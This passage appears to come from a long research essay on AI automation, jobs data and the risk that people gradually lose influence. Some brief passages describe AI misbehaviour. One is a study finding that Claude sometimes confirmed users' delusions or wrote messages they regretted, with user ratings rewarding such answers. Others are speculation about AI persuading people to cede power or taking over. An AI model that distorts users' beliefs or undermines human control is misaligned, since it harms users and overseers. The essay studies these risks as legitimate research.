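The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic, mainly because they expect change to be slow, with AI's largest economic effects taking decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in control. They see no need for drastic government intervention.

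Narayanan explained the reasoning in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* Researchers first improve the models. Companies then build products from them, and early users learn what the products are good for. In the last and slowest stage, whole organisations change how they work. For example, factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. They took 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, which let them rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line. Narayanan thinks this last stage has hardly begun for AI, even in software engineering, an early adopter.

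Slow change could lead to the same outcome, though. If employers took 40 years to replace everyone, people would still lose their leverage in the end. Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to describe that outcome, writing that they do not know what comes after the world they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers.

Their second argument matters more here, because it concerns whether employers will still need people. Narayanan compares the office worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. In a September 2026 note, he predicts that people will hand over anything they can specify as a task and keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to define. He considers this human bottleneck a good thing, because it gives people many points at which to supervise AI. If he is right, people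 will keep some influence because employers will still need them.

Narayanan's one important exception is AI systems building their successors with no people involved, which he says could break this balance. He suggests regulating that process directly. He and Kapoor have also become more explicit about the need to reform institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reform. They accept that slowing change can gain time, but oppose preserving existing arrangements for their own sake.

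### Is AI still spreading slowly?

Much of the disagreement about how fast AI is spreading comes from some people counting who has access to it and others counting who uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that this doesn't mean they use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT added models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

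More recent figures show faster growth. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who used AI for work every day rose from 15% in April 2025 to 23% in November, while the share who never used it for work fell from 58% to 45%. If daily use kept rising at that pace, it would pass 50% in late 2027. Electricity spread through factories much more slowly, but rebuilding a factory is a much bigger change than asking a chatbot for help every day.

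Large organisations still seem slow to adopt AI. *Data-centre slowdown*, a November 2026 opinion column in Mint, complains that AI can solve famous mathematical problems while the writer's bank still lacks a chatbot that can sort out a transfer. Unreliability may be part of the reason. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that their accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability, which includes giving consistent results and recognising their own mistakes, improved by only five or ten percentage points.

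People are taking up AI quickly and organisations are changing slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But a new insurer, for example, could use AI from its first day, with no old departments to reorganise. If it took customers from established insurers, the industry could change faster than the established companies do. AI companies are also trying to remove the delay. The Mint column describes a joint venture in which Anthropic places its own engineers in non-technology businesses.

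Slow adoption gives people time to respond only if governments move faster than adoption does. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of an institution that can't modernise is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

### How did kings lose their power?

Kulveit and Duvenaud both use the British monarchy to show how people can lose power while keeping their titles. Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin that kings started with absolute power and ended up as figureheads with very little freedom to act. Presidents and chief executives could similarly keep their offices while AI systems made the decisions.

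A reader of Davidson's essay objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament's wishes, lost a civil war and was beheaded in 1649. James II tried again and lost his throne in 1688. The American colonies won their independence by force, and the French executed Louis XVI in 1793. British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully only after seeing what happened to those who refused. In this reader's view, the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by the peaceful surrender of others, which is much closer to the traditional takeover scenario.

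Both accounts are partly right. Reason magazine dates the monarchy's loss of authority back to Magna Carta in 1215 and describes the seventeenth-century civil wars as shaping what followed. The main violence in Britain was over by the end of that century, but monarchs still rejected a law in 1708 and dismissed a government in 1834. Those powers then fell out of use without another war.

The two readings lead to different predictions. If people lose power quietly, elections will still take place on schedule, ministers will keep signing documents and no crisis will mark the change. Tracking how often officials reject an AI system's recommendations would then be useful. If that rate fell from one in five today to one in a thousand ten years later, the AI might simply have become better, so somebody would also have to check that a rejection still changed what happened. If people lose power only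 after a fight, open confrontations should come first, perhaps over budgets or control of the army. People would notice those, and the usual precautions against an AI takeover would help.

However, Charles I lost power even though he understood the threat and had an army, because he needed money. He couldn't pay for a war with Scotland without taxes from Parliament, so he recalled it in 1640, which gave his opponents leverage. The kings' story is therefore better evidence that people gain power when rulers need them than that rulers gradually lose power for no reason. It supports Kulveit and colleagues' claim that being needed matters, but it fits their picture of a quiet decline less well.

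AI might also persuade people to give up power. As a parallel, the same reader noted that the French court read Voltaire, who attacked its privileges, because few of its defenders were as witty. But the reader thought that if defenders of human interests paid for even 1% of AI-written content, that content could be about as entertaining as the rest, and people might prefer it because it was on their side.

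### What have people asked for so far?

Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% said so, while 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Concern isn't clearly rising, though. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, with slightly different questions. Young adults' views have shifted more. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of people under 30 believe AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

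The AP-NORC poll also shows that people worry about both jobs and control. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, compared with only about half for promoting innovation. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told AP reporters that his main concern was self-driving trucks taking his job, then brought up the film *Terminator*. He added that he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

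In the midterm elections the following month, Democrats won both houses of Congress. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, judged that AI decided few races but that strong AI laws had become much more likely. The new Congress doesn't take over until January 2027. President Trump, who could veto its bills, has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

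People inside the industry are mostly worried about a different problem, self-improving AI. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco is about it. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In the autumn, several company leaders called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

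Voters hear mainly about jobs and bills, while the industry debates control of its most advanced models. Neither discussion is directly about people losing influence because nobody needs their work. The industry's proposals for a slowdown would also leave much of today's automation in place. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that if companies stopped building stronger models, businesses could keep finding new uses for the existing ones. An insurer could still replace its claims handlers. A slowdown would mainly delay the replacement of people whose work AI can't yet do.

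So far, the pushback has affected training more than deployment. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then told the company they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

### Why seeing the problem may not be enough

People can understand a problem for decades without solving it, as they have with climate change. Governments agreed on a climate treaty in 1992, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Each country pays the full cost of its own cuts but gets only part of the benefit. AI companies face a similar choice, because a company that waits loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety rules that it might relax its requirements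 if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

Coordination does sometimes work. After the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries stopped making nearly all of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Only a few companies made most of these chemicals, and they found substitutes. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI too, which should make an agreement easier to monitor, but they have no substitute that would give them the same advantage over their rivals.

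In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson expects a gradual problem to be easier to fix than a sudden one. People could study it as it developed, use AI to help them respond, and would have an enormous incentive to act if everyone was losing power. But they may lose the means to act while they are still becoming convinced. Political pressure depends roughly on both how many people want action and how much leverage they have, so it could weaken even as support for action grows.

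| Year | Leverage left | People who want action | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| 6 | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| 8 | 20% | 100% | 20% |

By year 8 everybody wants action, but the pressure is no greater than it was at the start. If changing the law takes a pressure of 30%, people can do it only between about the middle of year 2 and the middle of year 7. If it takes 40%, they never can. Slower automation would lengthen the period in which people can change the law, and an early shock that alarmed them could make it start sooner.

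A law from those years could long outlast the pressure that produced it. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railway companies over how far apart the rails should be. Replacing the track later would have been very expensive, so the decision lasted. A law that reserved certain decisions for people would be easier to repeal, unless companies and governments had built their systems around it.

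## What do data on jobs and AI use show so far?

People can pass such laws in time only if they know their influence is shrinking. Influence is hard to measure directly, so researchers have to infer it from things they can count, such as jobs, wages and the ways people use AI.

### What would count as evidence?

If the frameworks are right, the labour share should fall and keep falling through booms and recessions. In the extreme scenario that Korinek, Jones and colleagues modelled, it falls by almost four percentage points a year, which would soon be visible in national statistics. Employment and pay should fall first in the jobs AI does well, and the losses should spread from junior to experienced workers. We should also see companies and governments making more decisions that nobody reviews, and people relying more on AI's judgement, even about their own lives.

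The frameworks would be weaker if, for example, the labour share stayed near 60% while AI did most office work, or if companies kept hiring people to check AI because courts and customers insisted on it.

Kulveit and colleagues propose a longer list of indicators for the economy, culture and the state. They admit these are hard to interpret because there is often no outside standard for judging how well a society serves its people. Statisticians already collect a few of them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, for example, tracks employment by age and by how much of each job AI could do.

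| What to measure | What would fit the frameworks | Does anyone collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | A long fall | Yes, national statistics offices |
| Employment in jobs AI can do | Losses that spread to experienced workers | Yes, from payroll records |
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | A steady rise | Only rough estimates |
| Major company decisions that AI mainly makes, and money it spends unsupervised | A steady rise | Apparently not, though AI companies publish data on how much users delegate |
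| Popular content that AI creates, and people's relationships with AI | More of both, and deeper relationships | Only in separate studies |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | Fewer decisions by people | Not systematically |
| Complexity of laws | Laws that people can't follow without AI | Only in separate studies |
| Whether voting and protest still change policy | A weaker effect | Political scientists study this, but rarely in connection with AI |

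The complexity of laws is probably the weakest of these indicators, since most people couldn't understand the tax code before AI either.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP data to follow the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could plausibly do.

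The data show no widespread job losses in the sample. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the occupations most exposed to AI.

People aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that young people's employment in the exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

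Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

Firms shrank their young workforce mostly by hiring fewer people. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Base pay changed little, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of pay in these occupations.

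This resembles the first stage of Drago and Laine's pyramid replacement, in which firms stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern of few layoffs but less hiring, based on interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude. At Anthropic, junior technical hiring fell from a 27% share to 9%, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The payroll data don't yet show the later stages, in which experienced staff and managers lose their jobs too.

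### Could something other than AI explain this?

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so firms postpone projects and hire fewer people.

A slowdown in hiring reduces the number of young employees, whatever its cause. Workers age out of the 22–25 group within four years, so a firm that stops hiring will soon have no employees in that group, even if it never dismisses anyone. The effect may be larger in occupations exposed to AI because many require a degree, so people often enter them at 22 or later.

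Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates could explain the fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI, using earlier estimates of how strongly each occupation responds to rates. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth before adjusting for interest rates, and by 17.8 after. The gap also kept growing after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. But the estimates of how occupations respond to rates come from before 2020 and mainly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

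Earlier over-hiring could explain part of the same pattern, since many technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. But leaving out technology firms or computer occupations hardly changes the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that, relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen about 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020. It was back at that level by late 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and has since fallen about another 17 points. The first 13 points of the fall could be a return to normal, but the rest took employment below where it was before the pandemic.

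Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimated effect from 18 points to 9, which falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The pandemic may have disrupted students' education and made recent graduates less attractive to employers. Or AI may be best at textbook knowledge, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect.

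Other evidence points more directly to AI. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, not in those where they mainly use it for help. They were largest in the states that used Claude most.

However, the decline looks much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs grew by only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, too little to distinguish from zero. The comparable figure in ADP's data was 13.2 points. Both sources show similar gaps of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services, but their results differ sharply in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the survey weights its answers may explain some of the difference. ADP's clients also tend to be larger than average, so some young people may have found jobs at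 smaller firms outside the sample.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence available by about June 2026 and described AI's overall effects on the labour market as "small and somewhat mixed". Most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

Their conclusion is compatible with a large effect on young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Even if AI caused the entire employment shortfall among these exposed young workers, it would amount to at most about 1.2% of the sample's jobs, which is easy to miss in a national total.

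AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some office jobs, because neither interest rates nor over-hiring explains why the losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. The size of the effect is much less certain. Applying the 19% figure to the whole country would be a mistake, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured how much of that figure is due to AI.

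Even a small loss of junior jobs could eventually leave too few experienced people to check AI's work, as at the insurer.

### What has AI done to economic output?

So far, AI has affected the American economy mainly through spending on data centres and higher share prices. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate both effects. He found that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the stock market boom raised the GDP estimate to about 0.6% and lowered the estimated unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

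Data centres have a small effect on GDP because most of their equipment is imported, and GDP counts only what a country produces. To use invented figures, suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported chips and servers. Statisticians count the $100 million as investment but subtract the $70 million of imports, so the project directly adds only $30 million to GDP. Higher share prices have a larger effect because shareholders feel richer and spend more, which creates work for others.

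The boom could therefore hide jobs lost to automation. If AI eliminated some office jobs while the boom created as many in construction and shops, the unemployment rate wouldn't change. The end of the boom would also raise unemployment, even if AI had replaced nobody. Both cases are a problem for plans such as Anthropic's policy framework, which ties its proposals to levels of unemployment. Governments would need to know which jobs had disappeared and why before choosing a remedy.

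Furman's estimates leave out gains in productivity, the amount people produce per hour. He thinks AI has started to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

Forecasts of future productivity gains vary widely. Anthropic once estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after counting the tasks Claude failed, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 after also allowing for parts of a job that AI can't speed up. These estimates used data from November 2025, and Anthropic expected later models to fail less often.

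### Are people handing over more decisions?

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use Claude. It distinguishes automation, in which Claude does a task with little input from the user, from augmentation, in which the two work together. Translating a document counts as automation, for example, while explaining a subject or checking a draft counts as augmentation.

For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its consumer app and from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. PPC Land reports that augmentation made up 53% of app conversations in February, up from 52% in November. Automation fell sharply in the business data, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how Anthropic's system classified the work, so the measured share can apparently change even when people use AI in much the same way.

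The June edition has a more useful measure, a rating from 1 to 5 of how much Claude decided for itself (Anthropic, 2026). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks, than in ordinary chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same kinds of work. A typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but only one prompt in Claude Code. People who switch to tools like Claude Code will probably make fewer of the small decisions along the way.

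Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 of these users. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. The people who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be right about their own prospects, but the people surveyed weren't typical workers. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

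Data from Anthropic show how hard it can be to keep checking AI's work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents working interactively with employees were putting in six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Some of them built tools to monitor the agents instead.

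People still limit what these agents can do. Business Today reports that the agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. These waits give employees a chance to intervene, but also give the company a reason to make the agents less dependent on them. Anthropic uses AI far more than most companies, so its experience may show what will happen elsewhere, or it may be an exception.

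These figures measure delegation, not whether people review the results. A person might write one prompt and then check the result carefully, or exchange 13 messages with Claude and publish the result without reading it.

### Do people rely too much on AI's judgement?

*Who's in Charge?* examined what happens when people bring AI their personal problems and beliefs. Duvenaud and Douglas, who both worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, wrote it with two researchers from Anthropic. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations held on Claude's consumer app during one week in December 2025.

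The paper defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. For example, if a town were deciding whether to clear a forest for a housing project, an AI assistant could disempower a resident by wrongly describing the forest as scrubland, pressuring the resident to care less about nature, or writing a letter to the council that didn't express the resident's views.

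Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. Someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form was a risk of distorting someone's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion that the government was spying on them. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

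The researchers found signs in 0.048% of conversations that people had adopted a distorted view of reality, and signs in 0.018% that they had acted against their values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The real rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice don't always return to say so.

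In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Approval was much lower when people had acted against their values, often with regret, but it was still above average when they had come to believe something false. Training AI to maximise such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. But in a test with invented conversations, one of the scoring models that Anthropic uses in training did not strongly reward or penalise disempowering answers.

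Conversations with this potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase appeared within high-risk topics too, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. But the sample includes only people who chose to rate a conversation. If better models give them fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, emotional conversations could make up a larger share of the ratings without becoming more common overall.

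The measurements are rough. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one step of a human's, but the scale has only four steps, so the classifier could rate a conversation severe when a person would rate it moderate. The study also covers only Claude. Because it looks at each conversation separately, it can't show whether someone came to depend on AI over several months.

The study also doesn't measure the loss that *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts. A person could understand the world accurately and act on their own values, and still have no say in how their country is run. The study is more relevant to whether people would notice such a loss, because many users approved of conversations that had left them believing something false.

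### Can employment data reveal a loss of influence?

Falling employment in one industry is poor evidence that workers are losing political influence. American manufacturers cut more than five million jobs between 2000 and 2010, and presidential candidates of both parties later competed for votes in the towns that had lost those jobs. The workers could still vote, and most could find other work, even if it paid less. Their experience doesn't show what would happen if employers no longer needed most people.

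People can also lose influence while keeping their jobs. Suppose the insurer had kept all 1,000 employees but asked each to approve eight of the AI's decisions on claims a day, without reading the files. Employment, wages and the labour share would stay the same, and the company would have a record of human approval for every decision. But if management told the AI to delay valid claims, the employees might not notice, and if they went on strike, the company could let the AI approve claims without them.

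A regulator could test this directly by planting a few wrong decisions among the real ones and counting how many the employees caught. It could also ask the company to run for a day without AI, and then a day without the employees. If claims processing stopped only on the day without AI, the employees would have little leverage left, however many were still on the payroll.

Testing people's influence over governments would be harder. Researchers could compare regions where AI had replaced many workers with similar regions where it hadn't, and check whether politicians became less likely to pass the laws that local people wanted. So few jobs have been lost so far that this comparison would probably find no effect yet, even if the frameworks are correct. But starting now would record how responsive politicians were before AI replaced many workers, which researchers couldn't measure as well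 later.

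## Which scenarios deserve priority?

Measuring how well governments respond to voters takes time and money. The researchers who do it could instead test AI systems for hidden aims, or study how to help people who are losing their jobs now. AI researchers have argued about such choices for at least a decade, at first over whether present harms or future risks mattered more. More recently, people who all worry about advanced AI have disagreed about which future to prepare for.

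### Present harms or future risks?

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) calls the two older factions presentists and futurists. Presentists want to focus on existing and near-term AI, while futurists want to focus on later AI that could transform the world.

Futurist worries about AI are almost as old as the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned that self-improving machines would leave human intelligence far behind. When early predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to narrow tasks, and some avoided the subject of human-level AI for fear of losing respectability. The dispute intensified after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in The New York Times in 2016 that fear of superintelligent machines distracted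 people from AI that might already be making workplaces and courts more unequal. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Baum writes that many futurists start from the ethical principle that every life counts equally. On this view, future lives count too, and there could be far more of them than there are people alive today, so even a small chance of extinction seems to outweigh almost any present problem. One of Crawford's examples was software for assessing criminals that led to harsher sentences for African-Americans. Baum notes the irony that a belief in equality leads people to oppose this bias but also leads futurists to treat it as a minor issue.

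Baum lists job market disruption among the presentists' concerns. The frameworks that link automation to alignment don't fit this classification, because they treat today's job losses as part of a long-term risk.

Baum would rather divide the field between people who develop AI to benefit society and people who develop it for its intellectual interest. Researchers who get used to considering the social effects of today's AI may keep doing so when more advanced AI arrives. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, also call the split between near- and long-term concerns a mistake. They argue that researchers of present harms could use the futurists' forecasts, and that policies and partnerships people set up now could affect the distant future. For example, a rule that let insurers reject claims without human review would be hard to reverse once the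 insurers had closed their claims departments.

### What do "near-term" and "long-term" mean?

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions. Job automation is a good example because it fits both labels on all four.

| Dimension | What researchers have to choose | Job automation at the near end | Job automation at the far end |
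|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's AI or much more advanced AI | Models that do junior office tasks | AGI that can do every job |
| Impacts | Effects now or much later | Fewer openings for graduates | Governments that no longer need their citizens' work |
| Certainty | Well-understood or speculative effects | Payroll records, though people dispute the causes | Predictions about a kind of society nobody has seen |
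| Extremity | Effects of any size or only very large ones | One person's lost job | A permanent loss of human control |

Each dimension is a spectrum, and a project can sit at a different point on each. Today's AI could have effects that last for decades. Even if it never improved, for example, the insurer could still run out of experienced reviewers. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own work in this area, the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI, because they thought other researchers had neglected it. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead. A new technology's effects are hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, it is often too late to change them. The essay suggests that the years in between may be a reasonable compromise.

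The labels can also hide what people disagree about. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never said it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and evidence can change them. In 2020, someone who expected slow AI progress had a good reason to deal with existing problems first, but the progress since then has made that reason much weaker. Other disagreements are about values. Someone who believes we should help the worst-off first may choose to work on low-paid workers' problems however fast AI improves.

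### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

People can act without settling these questions. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow a concept from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, the countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights didn't have to agree on where rights come from. Such agreements suit urgent problems where the deeper dispute won't end soon.

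Stix and Maas warn that public quarrels can damage a whole field. In 2003 two prominent scientists argued in print about what nanotechnology could ever do, leaving outsiders with a distorted view of the subject. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete demands, which helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting those systems.

Their examples of possible agreements include rules for military AI and for AI-generated disinformation. They don't propose a labour policy, though they expect job automation to become more disruptive as AI improves. One candidate is a law requiring large employers to report which decisions AI makes without human review. Unions could use the reports in pay negotiations, and economists could use them to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates. People who fear gradual disempowerment could track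 how much influence employees had lost, and people who fear a takeover could find out which services would stop if someone switched the AI off.

Such an agreement can break down when circumstances change. If the reports showed that a power company could no longer run without AI, the union might demand that the company rehire people, while the takeover researchers might be satisfied with a reliable off switch. Stix and Maas also worry that people will agree only on vague principles, such as "responsible" AI, which commit nobody to anything. Even a precise agreement about a law doesn't determine what a charity with money for ten researchers should have them study.

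### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. It compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. The philosopher Huw Price thought this was reckless. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

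Price gives a good reason to study extinction, but *Nature* also made a factual claim about attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

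Participants then rated different harms. If the distraction claim were right, people who had read about extinction should have worried less about immediate harms.

| Effect of reading about existential risk | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | Not asked in this form | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked in this form | +0.12, not significant |
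| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

The significance labels are adjusted for the dozens of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, some of which would look true by chance. Only one of the six effects on immediate harms was negative, and it disappeared in the larger June experiment. But all the June participants were American, so that experiment can't rule out some distraction among Britons. Every group in June thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and job losses were among the risks that worried participants most.

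This is decent evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or unemployment. But the headlines raised fear of extinction by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so they might not show what years of news coverage could do. Ratings also don't force trade-offs the way budgets do. A participant can give every harm a nine out of ten, but a ministry that hires a specialist in rogue AI may not be able to hire a labour economist too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

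The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* suggests that fears about AI might reinforce one another. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. Drawing partly on a test of messages with 1,063 people, they also argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms such as lost jobs, strained relationships and poor mental health. If so, gradual disempowerment may be easier to explain to voters than a robot uprising, because it starts with something they already fear. That would make it a useful subject for campaigners, but it wouldn't make the scenario more likely.

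### Why put today's workers first?

Some critics think the people AI already affects should come first. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text to help OpenAI make ChatGPT less toxic. Two months later, many AI experts signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter ignored harms companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers.

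Some experts share this priority. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that the most pressing current risk was corporations using AI unethically, not AI destroying humanity. Another said people wrongly expected catastrophe to come from rogue AI rather than from structural harms that accumulate slowly. These are selected answers, so they don't show how common either view is.

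People can take future AI risks seriously and still put workers first. Someone might believe in a 10% chance of extinction and also think that an employer who mistreats people today owes them help now. Another, more practical argument is that workers who win a say over automation while they can still strike are protecting a power that later generations would find hard to win back. But that argument wouldn't justify every kind of help. Better pay for data labellers, for example, is worth fighting for, but it wouldn't stop AI from replacing them.

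### How much less likely is gradual disempowerment?

The best-known comparison among people who worry mainly about advanced AI comes from Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

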